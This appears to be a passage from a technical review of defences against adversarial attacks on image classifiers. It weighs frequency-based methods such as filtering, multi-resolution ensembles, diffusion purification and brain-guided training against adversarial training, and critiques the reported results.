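A detector's accuracy also depends heavily on the pictures used to train it. A detector trained on ImageNet was at least 99 per cent accurate on three sets of face photographs. But when Wang and colleagues trained it on one of the face sets and tested it on ImageNet, it was 59 per cent accurate and, judging by the figures, flagged 82 per cent of the clean photographs. Faces have different spectra from other subjects, so the detector had probably learned to treat any unfamiliar detail as a perturbation.

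The attackers in these experiments didn't try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew its features could penalise perturbations that show up in them, which would push the changes into frequencies and positions that the detector doesn't measure. The secret key is supposed to prevent this. Wang and colleagues justify it with earlier proofs about choosing features at random, but they acknowledge that someone who could query the detector often enough might still reconstruct it. They suggest blocking users who send too many queries and changing the key periodically. Their detector is also unsuitable for attacks that don't resemble noise, such as recolouring an object.

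### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, borrowed another idea from human vision. People see an object many times, with varying blur and from slightly different eye positions, while a network usually gets a single sharp picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore gave a network four copies of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, enlarged to the same size. They also added random noise, a small shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour to each copy.

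The four copies can hold frequencies up to 16, 8, 4 and 2 cycles per image. Together they keep all of the image's content, because the 32-pixel copy is at full resolution, but the coarsest content appears in all four and the finest in only one. The network needs some retraining to accept the extra inputs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also took a prediction from each of the network's intermediate layers, because attacks on the final layer had little effect on most of the earlier ones. They combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each category, so that no single layer can determine the answer.

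They reported a robust accuracy of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, without any adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks at the time scored 74 and 43 per cent. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with a budget of 8 levels. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 90 and 68 per cent. These scores came from combining three complete models. Using multiple resolutions alone gave a robust accuracy of 41 and 25 per cent.

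Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that gradient masking had inflated the defence's reported results. They rebuilt the network's last layer to guarantee that every picture had a successful perturbation within the budget. The original attack found one only 60 per cent of the time, so it was too weak to measure robustness. They then trained the defence with its official code and tested 100 pictures from each set with increasingly effective attacks.

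| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The better of two further refined attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attack included changes that made it stronger than AutoAttack. The one that lowered accuracy most on CIFAR-10 was to compute the perturbation against a version of the defence without CrossMax, which had mostly been masking the gradient, and then apply it to the full defence.

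An earlier version of the re-evaluation reported an accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to a programming error. Each round of the attack started from the result of the previous one with a fresh budget, so after 20 rounds a pixel could have changed by 160 levels instead of 8. The table gives the corrected results. Fort also attacked a larger version of the model and reported a preliminary accuracy of just over 20 per cent on CIFAR-100, which is higher than 13.6 per cent but still far below 48 per cent.

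Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what a picture looks like. He showed two of them to a lecture audience with a short list of possible answers, and people made the same mistakes as the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If this were common, robust accuracy would understate how well the model agrees with people. Two examples are too few to show that it is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations looked like anything. They conclude that arguments from human vision can be useful for intuition but "are by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

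### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from pictures, and it can generate a new picture from pure noise. In diffusion purification, the defender adds a moderate amount of noise to a suspicious picture to mask the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

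*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that adding more noise generally improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Too much noise reduces both. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) report results for an earlier method on ImageNet at noise settings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. As the noise increased, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 41 to 48 per cent and then fell to 42, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 74 to 73 and then 62 per cent.

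Pei and colleagues found that attacks disturb both the amplitudes and the phases of a picture more as frequency increases. Random noise, however, damages every frequency, including low ones that the attack had barely touched. Their method, FreqPure, therefore uses the attacked picture as a guide to the low frequencies. At each step of the noise removal, it does the following:

1. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean picture.
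2. Take the Fourier transforms of the estimate and of the attacked picture.
3. Replace the estimate's low-frequency amplitudes with those of the attacked picture.
4. Move the estimate's low-frequency phases, where necessary, to within a set distance of the attacked picture's phases.
5. Transform the result back into a picture and continue.

In FreqPure, the diffusion model supplies the high frequencies, filling in plausible fine detail that fits the coarse content. A low-pass filter would instead leave a blurred picture that the classifier may not recognise.

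The results below are for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels and the same classifier design throughout. The middle row is for a similar purification method that doesn't treat low frequencies separately.

| Defence | No attack | AutoAttack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqPure | 92.2% | 77.4% | 59.4% |
| Purification by Lee and Kim (2023) | 90.2% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial training by Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 88.5% | 63.4% | 65.9% |

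An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so the defences should be compared on their lowest accuracy under attack. This was 59.4 per cent for FreqPure and 63.4 per cent for adversarial training. FreqPure is slightly less robust but nearly 4 points more accurate on unaltered pictures. With a larger classifier, the lowest accuracies were 62.5 and 66.6 per cent respectively. FreqPure would have scored well above adversarial training if only AutoAttack had been used, and it kept 89 per cent accuracy against an attack that approximates the gradient more crudely.

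FreqPure did much better on ImageNet. Under an attack with a budget of 4 levels, it was 59.8 per cent accurate, compared with 39.1 per cent for the best of three adversarially trained networks. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 71.9 per cent. But those networks dated from 2019 and 2020, and the ImageNet attack took only 20 steps, a tenth as many as on CIFAR-10.

The frequency guidance accounts for only a small part of this performance. Removing it lowered FreqPure's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 77.4 to 71.7 per cent. Under the stronger attack, FreqPure led Lee and Kim's method by 3.6 points. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such a defence is hard to evaluate because attackers can't yet calculate gradients through it quickly and accurately. After what happened to the multi-resolution defence, it would be sensible to treat 59.4 per cent as an upper limit.

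### Unaware attackers and random noise

Filtering is still useful against an attacker who doesn't expect it. An early version of SHIELD that used only three JPEG quality levels and a vote came 16th out of more than 100 entries in a 2017 competition. JPEG compression is also fast, and Das and colleagues compressed 50,000 pictures on a desktop computer in under two minutes. But keeping the filter secret gives weak protection, since there are few standard filters and an attacker can try them all. Low-frequency attacks can also get past a low-pass filter even if the attacker doesn't know it is there.

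Random noise, such as the grain from a camera sensor in poor light, doesn't adapt to the defence. If it is spread evenly over the gratings, a low-pass filter removes most of it. In *Can object-specific frequency information from labeled data improve a CNN's robustness*, Mertzanis, Tömen and colleagues tested filtering against noise with a network that finds ears of wheat in photographs of fields. They compared a simple blur with a filter that kept only frequencies close to those of the labelled ears. Both improved detection in noisy pictures and slightly reduced it in clean ones.

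The special filter was hardly better than the blur, although making it added almost an hour to training. Mertzanis and colleagues describe the noise as a black-box attack, but it was not designed to fool the network, so the experiment is evidence only about noise.

The loss of accuracy on clean pictures depends partly on whether the network was trained on filtered ones. In the 2018 tests, JPEG at quality 20 lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8 points for a network that had not trained on compressed ones. SHIELD, whose networks had, lost 3.5 points, although it also compressed many blocks less severely. Training a network with a permanent blur on its input takes this approach further.

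## Trials of training networks to rely on low frequencies

Networks that resist adversarial attacks tend to rely more on low frequencies than ordinary networks do. But training a network to rely on low frequencies usually improves its robustness only slightly, and sometimes not at all. The robust networks' reliance on low frequencies is therefore probably a side effect of whatever makes them robust.

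### Networks that imitate mouse and monkey brains

Some of the evidence for a link between low frequencies and robustness came from networks trained on brain recordings. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) studied two networks trained to classify pictures and imitate an animal's visual cortex at the same time, a method they call neural regularisation.

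The researchers trained the first network with recordings from V1 in mice. For each pair of pictures, they calculated how similar the mouse's two patterns of brain activity were. Training penalized the network whenever its own internal responses to the pair were more or less similar than the mouse's. They trained the second network to predict the responses of cells in monkey V1 from the same internal features it used to classify pictures.

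Li and colleagues then attacked each network and an ordinary one of the same design. For each picture, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They also measured the half-power frequency of these perturbations.

| Network | Pictures | Smallest successful perturbation, on average | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, in grey | 1.34 levels | 0.442 cycles per pixel |
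| The same, with mouse data | CIFAR-10, in grey | 3.09 | 0.316 |
| Ordinary VGG-19 | Tiny ImageNet, in grey | 1.93 | 0.316 |
| The same, with monkey data | Tiny ImageNet, in grey | 2.64 | 0.306 |

With the mouse data, an attacker needed perturbations more than twice as large, and their half-power frequency fell from about 14 to 10 cycles per image. White noise in images of this size has a half-power frequency of about 13, so the perturbations went from slightly finer than white noise to slightly coarser. They were still much finer than the photographs, which have half their energy below about 4 cycles per image if their spectrum is 1/f².

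The network also remained easy to fool. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually allowed perturbations of up to 8 levels. The smallest perturbations that fooled this network averaged 3.09 levels, with a standard deviation of 1.61, so an attack with the usual limit would succeed on nearly every picture.

The monkey data also made the second network more robust, but hardly changed the frequencies it relied on. The smallest successful perturbation grew by 37 per cent, while the half-power frequency fell by only 0.010, less than the uncertainty in either measurement. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than a shift to low frequencies. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 encodes other robust features as well.

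They explain the difference between the two animals by their eyesight. Cells in mouse V1 respond best to about 0.04 cycles per degree, and those in monkey V1 to about 2.43. At the sizes the animals saw the pictures, these equal 2.7 and 16.3 cycles per image. The monkey's preferred frequency is within the band of roughly 11 to 32 cycles per image that people use to recognise objects, while the mouse's is two octaves below that band. The network with the strongest shift to low frequencies was therefore imitating an animal that sees much less detail than people do.

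### Hybrid images and a fixed blur

A perturbation's spectrum is only an indirect measure of which frequencies a network uses, so Li and colleagues also tested the networks on hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. They varied the cutoff between the two, and they define a network's reversal frequency as the cutoff at which it is equally likely to classify the image as either picture. A network with a low reversal frequency needs only a few low frequencies to classify the image as the picture they come from.

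The reversal frequency fell from 8.4 to 5.9 cycles per image with the mouse data and from 13.6 to 12.0 with the monkey data. The two pairs are not directly comparable because the monkey network's images were twice as wide in pixels. By this measure, both networks shifted towards low frequencies, again more so with the mouse data.

The researchers then examined networks trained without brain data, most of them from a public collection called RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, they compared six ordinary networks with seven adversarially trained ones and two trained to cope with everyday image damage such as noise and fog. The perturbations that fooled the robust networks all had lower half-power frequencies than those that fooled the ordinary ones, and these frequencies tended to be lower for networks that withstood larger perturbations. The researchers found a similar relationship on ImageNet.

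To impose the preference directly, Li and colleagues trained a network with a fixed Gaussian blur as its first layer. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, where a pixel at a distance of Δx columns and Δy rows has a weight proportional to

exp( −(Δx² + Δy²) / 2σ² )

They chose σ = 1.5 pixels, which kept accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at about 90 per cent. In these images, which are 32 pixels wide, this blur halves the amplitude at 4 cycles per image and reduces it to about 6 per cent at 8 cycles per image. The attack took the blur layer into account because it could calculate gradients through it.

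Li and colleagues describe the blurred network's robustness as comparable to that of the more sophisticated methods, but those methods include training for noise and fog, so this is a weaker claim than matching the best adversarial training. Shao and colleagues point out that a blur layer changes the gradients that drive both the training and the attack. A gain could therefore come from smoother gradients rather than from the frequencies the network uses.

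When Li and colleagues varied the blur's σ between 1 and 3 pixels, accuracy on pictures with everyday damage was highest at a moderate blur and fell on either side. Most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lay close to the same curve, which suggests that their frequency preference explains much of how they handle such damage. On ImageNet, networks lay further from the curve. The two adversarially trained ones did worse on damaged pictures than the ordinary network, although they relied more on low frequencies. Li and colleagues conclude that some robust features of larger pictures may not be entirely low-frequency.

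### Robust networks and macaque cortex

Robust networks also resemble the monkey visual system in some ways, even when they are trained without brain data. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) tested 40 ImageNet networks, 14 of which had undergone some form of training against perturbations. They showed each network small patches of grating at ten frequencies, ten orientations and ten phases. In the layer that best predicted recordings from macaque V1, they recorded which frequency each artificial neuron responded to most strongly, then scored how closely these preferred frequencies matched those of real V1 cells.

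Networks that were more accurate under attack had more monkey-like frequency preferences, with a correlation of 0.544. They also predicted the responses of V1 cells better, with a correlation of 0.772. Part of both correlations may reflect a difference between the 14 robust networks and the 26 ordinary ones, since training against perturbations changes networks in many ways.

The robust networks had more neurons that preferred middle frequencies, around 3 cycles per degree. Kong and colleagues assumed that a picture spans 6.4 degrees, so 3 cycles per degree is about 19 cycles per image, the same as the centre of the human band. The robust networks still had many neurons that preferred the finest gratings, of 56 cycles per image. The study therefore supports a link between robustness and middle frequencies at least as well as it supports a link with low frequencies.

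Correlations like these don't show that changing a network's frequency preference would make it robust. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) illustrates the problem with shape. Adversarially trained networks rely more on shape than ordinary ones do, but one training method that increased reliance on shape did not improve robustness to everyday image damage. To test whether relying on low frequencies causes robustness, researchers have to impose that preference on a network and then attack it.

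### Requiring the same answer for a blurred picture

Bernhard and colleagues imposed the preference through the loss function. Let s(x) be the scores that the network gives to the possible categories for picture x, and let x_low and x_high be low-pass and high-pass versions of the picture. Training minimises

L(x, y) + λ₁ · ‖s(x) − s(x_low)‖² + λ₂ · ‖s(x) − s(x_high)‖²

where L is the ordinary classification loss for the correct label y. The second term penalises the network for scoring a picture and its blurred version differently, and the third does the same for the high-pass version. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each penalty matters. With λ₂ = 0, only the low-frequency constraint remains.

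Before using this loss, the researchers trained some networks only on low-pass pictures and others only on high-pass pictures, then tested whether perturbations made against one network also fooled another. The stronger the low-pass filter, the less often perturbations transferred between the ordinary network and the low-pass one, in either direction. Perturbations made against the ordinary network usually fooled the high-pass networks, but those made against high-pass networks transferred poorly to the ordinary one when the filter left only the highest frequencies.

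Bernhard and colleagues conclude that robustness is strongly related to low-frequency features, and that perturbations limited to high frequencies are inefficient. The first conclusion is too strong. If a perturbation fails to transfer to a network, that shows only that this one doesn't work on it, and an attacker can make another. When the researchers directly attacked a network trained on low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images, the perturbation shifted to low frequencies.

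They then trained networks with the new loss at several cutoffs and attacked them using projected gradient descent, with perturbations of up to ε = 0.03, or nearly 8 levels. The images came from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, and a small version of ImageNet with ten broad categories. The table gives the best robust accuracy across all cutoffs.

| Pictures | Low-frequency constraint | Low- and high-frequency constraints together |
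|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 0.12 |
| Small ImageNet | 0.0 | 0.36 |

The low-frequency constraint worked only on house numbers, where robust accuracy was 0.41 with a cutoff of 6 cycles per image in each direction but zero with a cutoff of 10. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to which frequencies carry the useful information. A digit is legible from low frequencies, and an ordinary network trained on house numbers was already insensitive to fine noise. The information in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures is spread over the whole frequency range. When the researchers removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 pictures and trained with the same constraint, robust accuracy rose, but to no more than 0.11.

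The formula suggests another reason for the zeros. The penalty makes the network treat a training picture and its blurred version alike, but it doesn't limit how much a small change to the low frequencies can affect the scores. It also doesn't cover high-frequency patterns that don't occur in the training pictures, and an attacker can use those.

On the small ImageNet set, the two constraints together reached 0.36 when the low-pass version kept frequencies below 40 cycles per image and the high-pass version kept those above 20. This is a large gain for a method without adversarial training, but other cutoffs gave zero. Because the result depends on both low and high frequencies, it isn't evidence for relying on low ones. The researchers followed published guidelines for detecting gradient masking, but other defences have failed, so the test is worth repeating with a wider range of attacks.

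### Adding the constraint to adversarial training

Bernhard and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training by replacing x with the attacked picture x + δ throughout the formula. The table shows some of their results as percentages, with accuracy on unaltered pictures first and robust accuracy second. The cutoffs are in cycles per image.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
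| Adversarial training alone | 84 and 55 | 93 and 54 |
| With low-frequency constraint (below 4) | 79 and 60 | 90 and 59 |
| With high-frequency constraint (above 4) | 84 and 58 | 87 and 56 |
| With both (below 10, above 4) | 84 and 58 | 92 and 66 |
| With both (below 2, above 10) | 80 and 61 | 92 and 60 |

On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency constraint raised robust accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the cutoff, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 2 to 5 points. With a cutoff of 6 cycles per image, the high-frequency constraint raised robust accuracy by 5 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already pushes a network towards low frequencies, so a further push in that direction adds less.

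They say they count only improvements with practically no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. But the 6-point gain they highlight for CIFAR-10 came with a 4-point loss, from 84 to 80 per cent. The best result for house numbers is more convincing, with a gain of 12 points and a loss of 1.

### Changing the spectrum of the gradient

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, acted on the gradient that an attacker follows to build a perturbation, which is a more direct way to change the frequencies at which a network is sensitive. They took the Fourier transform of the gradient and calculated a score for the balance between its low and high frequencies. Along one row of frequencies with amplitudes M₁ (the lowest) to Mₙ (the highest), the score is

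B = M₁^α₁ · M₂^α₂ · … · Mₙ^αₙ

where the exponents fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. The training then rewards a high B. With only three frequencies, the exponents would be 1, 0 and −1, and B would be M₁/M₃.

The exponents add up to zero, so doubling every amplitude leaves B unchanged. The method therefore changes how a network's sensitivity is distributed over frequencies but not how sensitive it is overall. A network whose gradient is large at low frequencies is still easy to attack there.

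On CIFAR-10, using the low-frequency reward to change the gradient gave no protection by itself. Accuracy under projected gradient descent was 0 per cent with or without it. Chan and colleagues had more success when they added the reward to a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it finds each perturbation in one step. That training alone gave 85 per cent accuracy against one-step attacks but only 0.01 per cent against projected gradient descent. Adding the reward raised accuracy against projected gradient descent to 46 per cent, close to the 50 per cent from full adversarial training, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 85 to 80 per cent.

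The rise from almost nothing to 46 per cent isn't strong evidence for low frequencies, because GradAlign, an existing method that doesn't target any frequency band, raised the result of the same one-step training to 47 per cent. Both methods probably stop the network from learning a defence that works only against one-step attacks. On images of house numbers, the low-frequency reward was unreliable, averaging 20 per cent with a standard deviation of 16, while GradAlign consistently reached about 47 per cent.

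Adding the reward to the low-compute adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise from 69 to 77 per cent, but lowered accuracy on pictures with fog from 63 to 57 per cent. Yin and colleagues found the same trade-off in other robust networks.

### Networks guided by human brain recordings

Human brain data provide a better test than mouse data of whether people's use of frequencies makes them robust. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate seven areas along the ventral stream, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area near its far end. The data came from people who looked at thousands of photographs in a powerful brain scanner. Training a network takes far more pictures than anyone can view in a scanner, so the researchers first built a model of each area to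 predict its response to new pictures. Each network then learned to classify ImageNet pictures while matching the predictions for one area.

All seven networks withstood attacks better than the control networks, and those guided by later areas generally did better than those guided by earlier ones. The order was the same for five kinds of attack. One set of controls, which received brain responses to the wrong pictures, showed no improvement, so the benefit must have come from the match between pictures and responses.

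In 2026, Shao and colleagues tested whether the frequencies that the networks used could explain this benefit. They calculated the share of the perturbations' power in each octave, then compared the change in each share with the gain in robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls.

| Frequencies, in cycles per image | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
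| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

In the 2023 masking experiment, people recognized objects using the octave from 28 to 56, and this band's correlation with robustness is almost perfect. From these results alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that people are robust because they use this band, and that networks should copy them.

There were already reasons to be cautious about the correlations. They compare the rank order of only ten networks, and the shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so a rise in one octave forces a fall elsewhere. In the later analysis of the masking data, most of the human band also lies below the octave with the highest correlation.

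### Training towards chosen bands

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by training new networks to prefer particular frequencies. They did this by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in some of the training pictures, which keeps the contrast at those frequencies but destroys the edges and shapes they convey. The new phase of each grating is

φ′ = angle of [ M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφ_r) ]

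where φ is the original phase, φ_r is a random one, and M is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on frequency. Where M is 1 the phase stays the same, and where M is 0 it becomes random. The amplitudes never change.

The researchers scrambled the unwanted frequencies instead of filtering them out because filtering removes them from only some pictures, and the network can still use them in the rest. Scrambled frequencies are misleading, so training with them discourages the network more strongly from using those frequencies.

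The researchers trained ResNet-18s from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, using five random starting points for each condition. They scrambled 30 or 50 per cent of the training pictures. They left the test pictures unscrambled and attacked them with budgets from 1 to 7 levels. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget.

| Frequencies with intact phases | Effect on robustness |
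|---|---|
| The human band | Lower, and lower still with more scrambled pictures |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Same or slightly higher |
| Those that a Gaussian blur of σ = 1.5 pixels preserves | Same or slightly higher |
| Those that a mixture of weaker and stronger blurs preserves | Same or slightly higher |
| The human band in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |

The training shifted each network's adversarial perturbations towards the chosen frequencies, as intended. Yet training networks to rely on the band that had correlated almost perfectly with robustness made them less robust. Training them to rely on both that band and the lowest frequencies most closely reproduced the pattern in the brain-guided networks, but didn't improve robustness either.

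Shao and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, scrambling only the human band or only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Both made the networks less robust, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced robustness more. The human band is therefore not especially necessary for a network's robustness.

The brain-guided networks had started from pretrained weights, so Shao and colleagues trained two more low-frequency networks in the same way to make the comparison fairer. One preferred frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Its shift towards low frequencies was about twice as large as that of the guided networks, but it was no more robust than any of them. The other, trained with the mixture of blurs, had a shift up to four times as large. It was about as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area, which showed hardly any shift.

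The networks with the largest shifts toward low frequencies were not the most robust. This is the strongest evidence that a preference for low frequencies isn't the main reason brain guidance works. The network with the mixture of blurs still matched one of the better brain-guided networks without any brain data, a better result than Shao and colleagues' description of the low-frequency gains as "modest" might suggest.

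The gain also depends on the training method. When training used ordinary filtering instead of phase scrambling, no condition improved robustness. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports related experiments that used filtering and added noise, and none of those improved robustness either.

### Frequency preference as a by-product

Shao and colleagues conclude that brain guidance changes how a network represents images, and that this in turn changes which frequencies it relies on. They propose that the ventral stream groups different views of the same object together and separates them from views of other objects. Features that stay stable across views would help with this, and many may happen to lie at low frequencies or in the human band. Training a network to use those bands teaches it which frequencies to use but not which features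 to extract from them.

The researchers compared the networks with brain recordings of one person looking at 1,000 photographs. For every pair of photographs, they measured how much the responses differed in the brain and in each network, then correlated the two sets of differences. Most of the networks trained to favour particular frequencies were no more similar to the brain than an ordinary network. Training with the strong mixture of blurs slightly increased similarity to visual areas V1 and V4, but far less than brain guidance did.

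The experiment used only one small network design and 50 categories. The researchers imposed the preference through the training pictures, whereas the brain's preferences may partly come from its structure, such as the size of the area each cell responds to. A network with built-in limits on its filters might therefore behave differently. The researchers also did not adjust the measure of robustness for accuracy on unaltered pictures, so a network that had become worse at recognising objects in general would score lower too.

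It is also unclear which band the human-band networks learned to rely on. The published formula centres the band at "4.5 octaves". Counted from 1.75 cycles per image, the lowest band in the masking experiment, that is 39.6 cycles, the centre of the 28 to 56 octave. Counted from 1 cycle, as the formula is written, it is 22.6 cycles, close to the revised human centre of about 19. The first reading fits the rest of the paper better. If it is right, nobody has yet tested the revised band on its own.

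### Current adversarial training

Adversarial training still makes networks far more robust than any method based on frequencies alone. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench for a budget of 8 levels. The competitive ones rely on adversarial training, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which describes one of the most effective current versions of the technique.

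That version adds images from a diffusion model to the training set. Adversarial training needs many images, because with too few, a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones. For CIFAR-10, the researchers therefore added 50 million synthetic images to the real ones. They also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal responses to each image, much as Shao and colleagues had trained networks to match the brain's responses.

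The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of about 8 levels. The last two rows give results against AutoAttack, which is generally harder to withstand than the projected gradient descent used in the other rows.

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency constraint (Bernhard and colleagues) | Up to 92% | 0% |
| Low-frequency gradient (Chan and colleagues) | 93% | 0% |
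| Low- and high-frequency constraints (Bernhard and colleagues) | 95% | 12% |
| One-step adversarial training with low-frequency gradient (Chan and colleagues) | 80% | 46% |
| Adversarial training alone (Bernhard and colleagues) | 84% | 55% |
| Adversarial training with synthetic pictures | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| The same, matched to the diffusion model | 95.1% | 72.0% |

The networks differ in size and design, which could explain small differences between rows but not the large gap between the frequency methods and adversarial training. The best current network is also as accurate on unaltered pictures as any frequency-constrained network. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels, the new method reached 76.3 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 56.4 per cent under AutoAttack.

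The training takes considerable computing time, whereas adding a blur layer takes almost none. In the CIFAR experiments, each epoch (one round of training) took about two minutes on four high-end graphics processors, and the best network trained for 2,000 epochs, or nearly three days.

The researchers also tested the low-frequency explanation on a diffusion model itself. They froze the model's internal features, trained a simple classifier on them, and attacked the classifier. The perturbations had less high-frequency content than those against an ordinary network, much like the perturbations against adversarially trained networks. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones.
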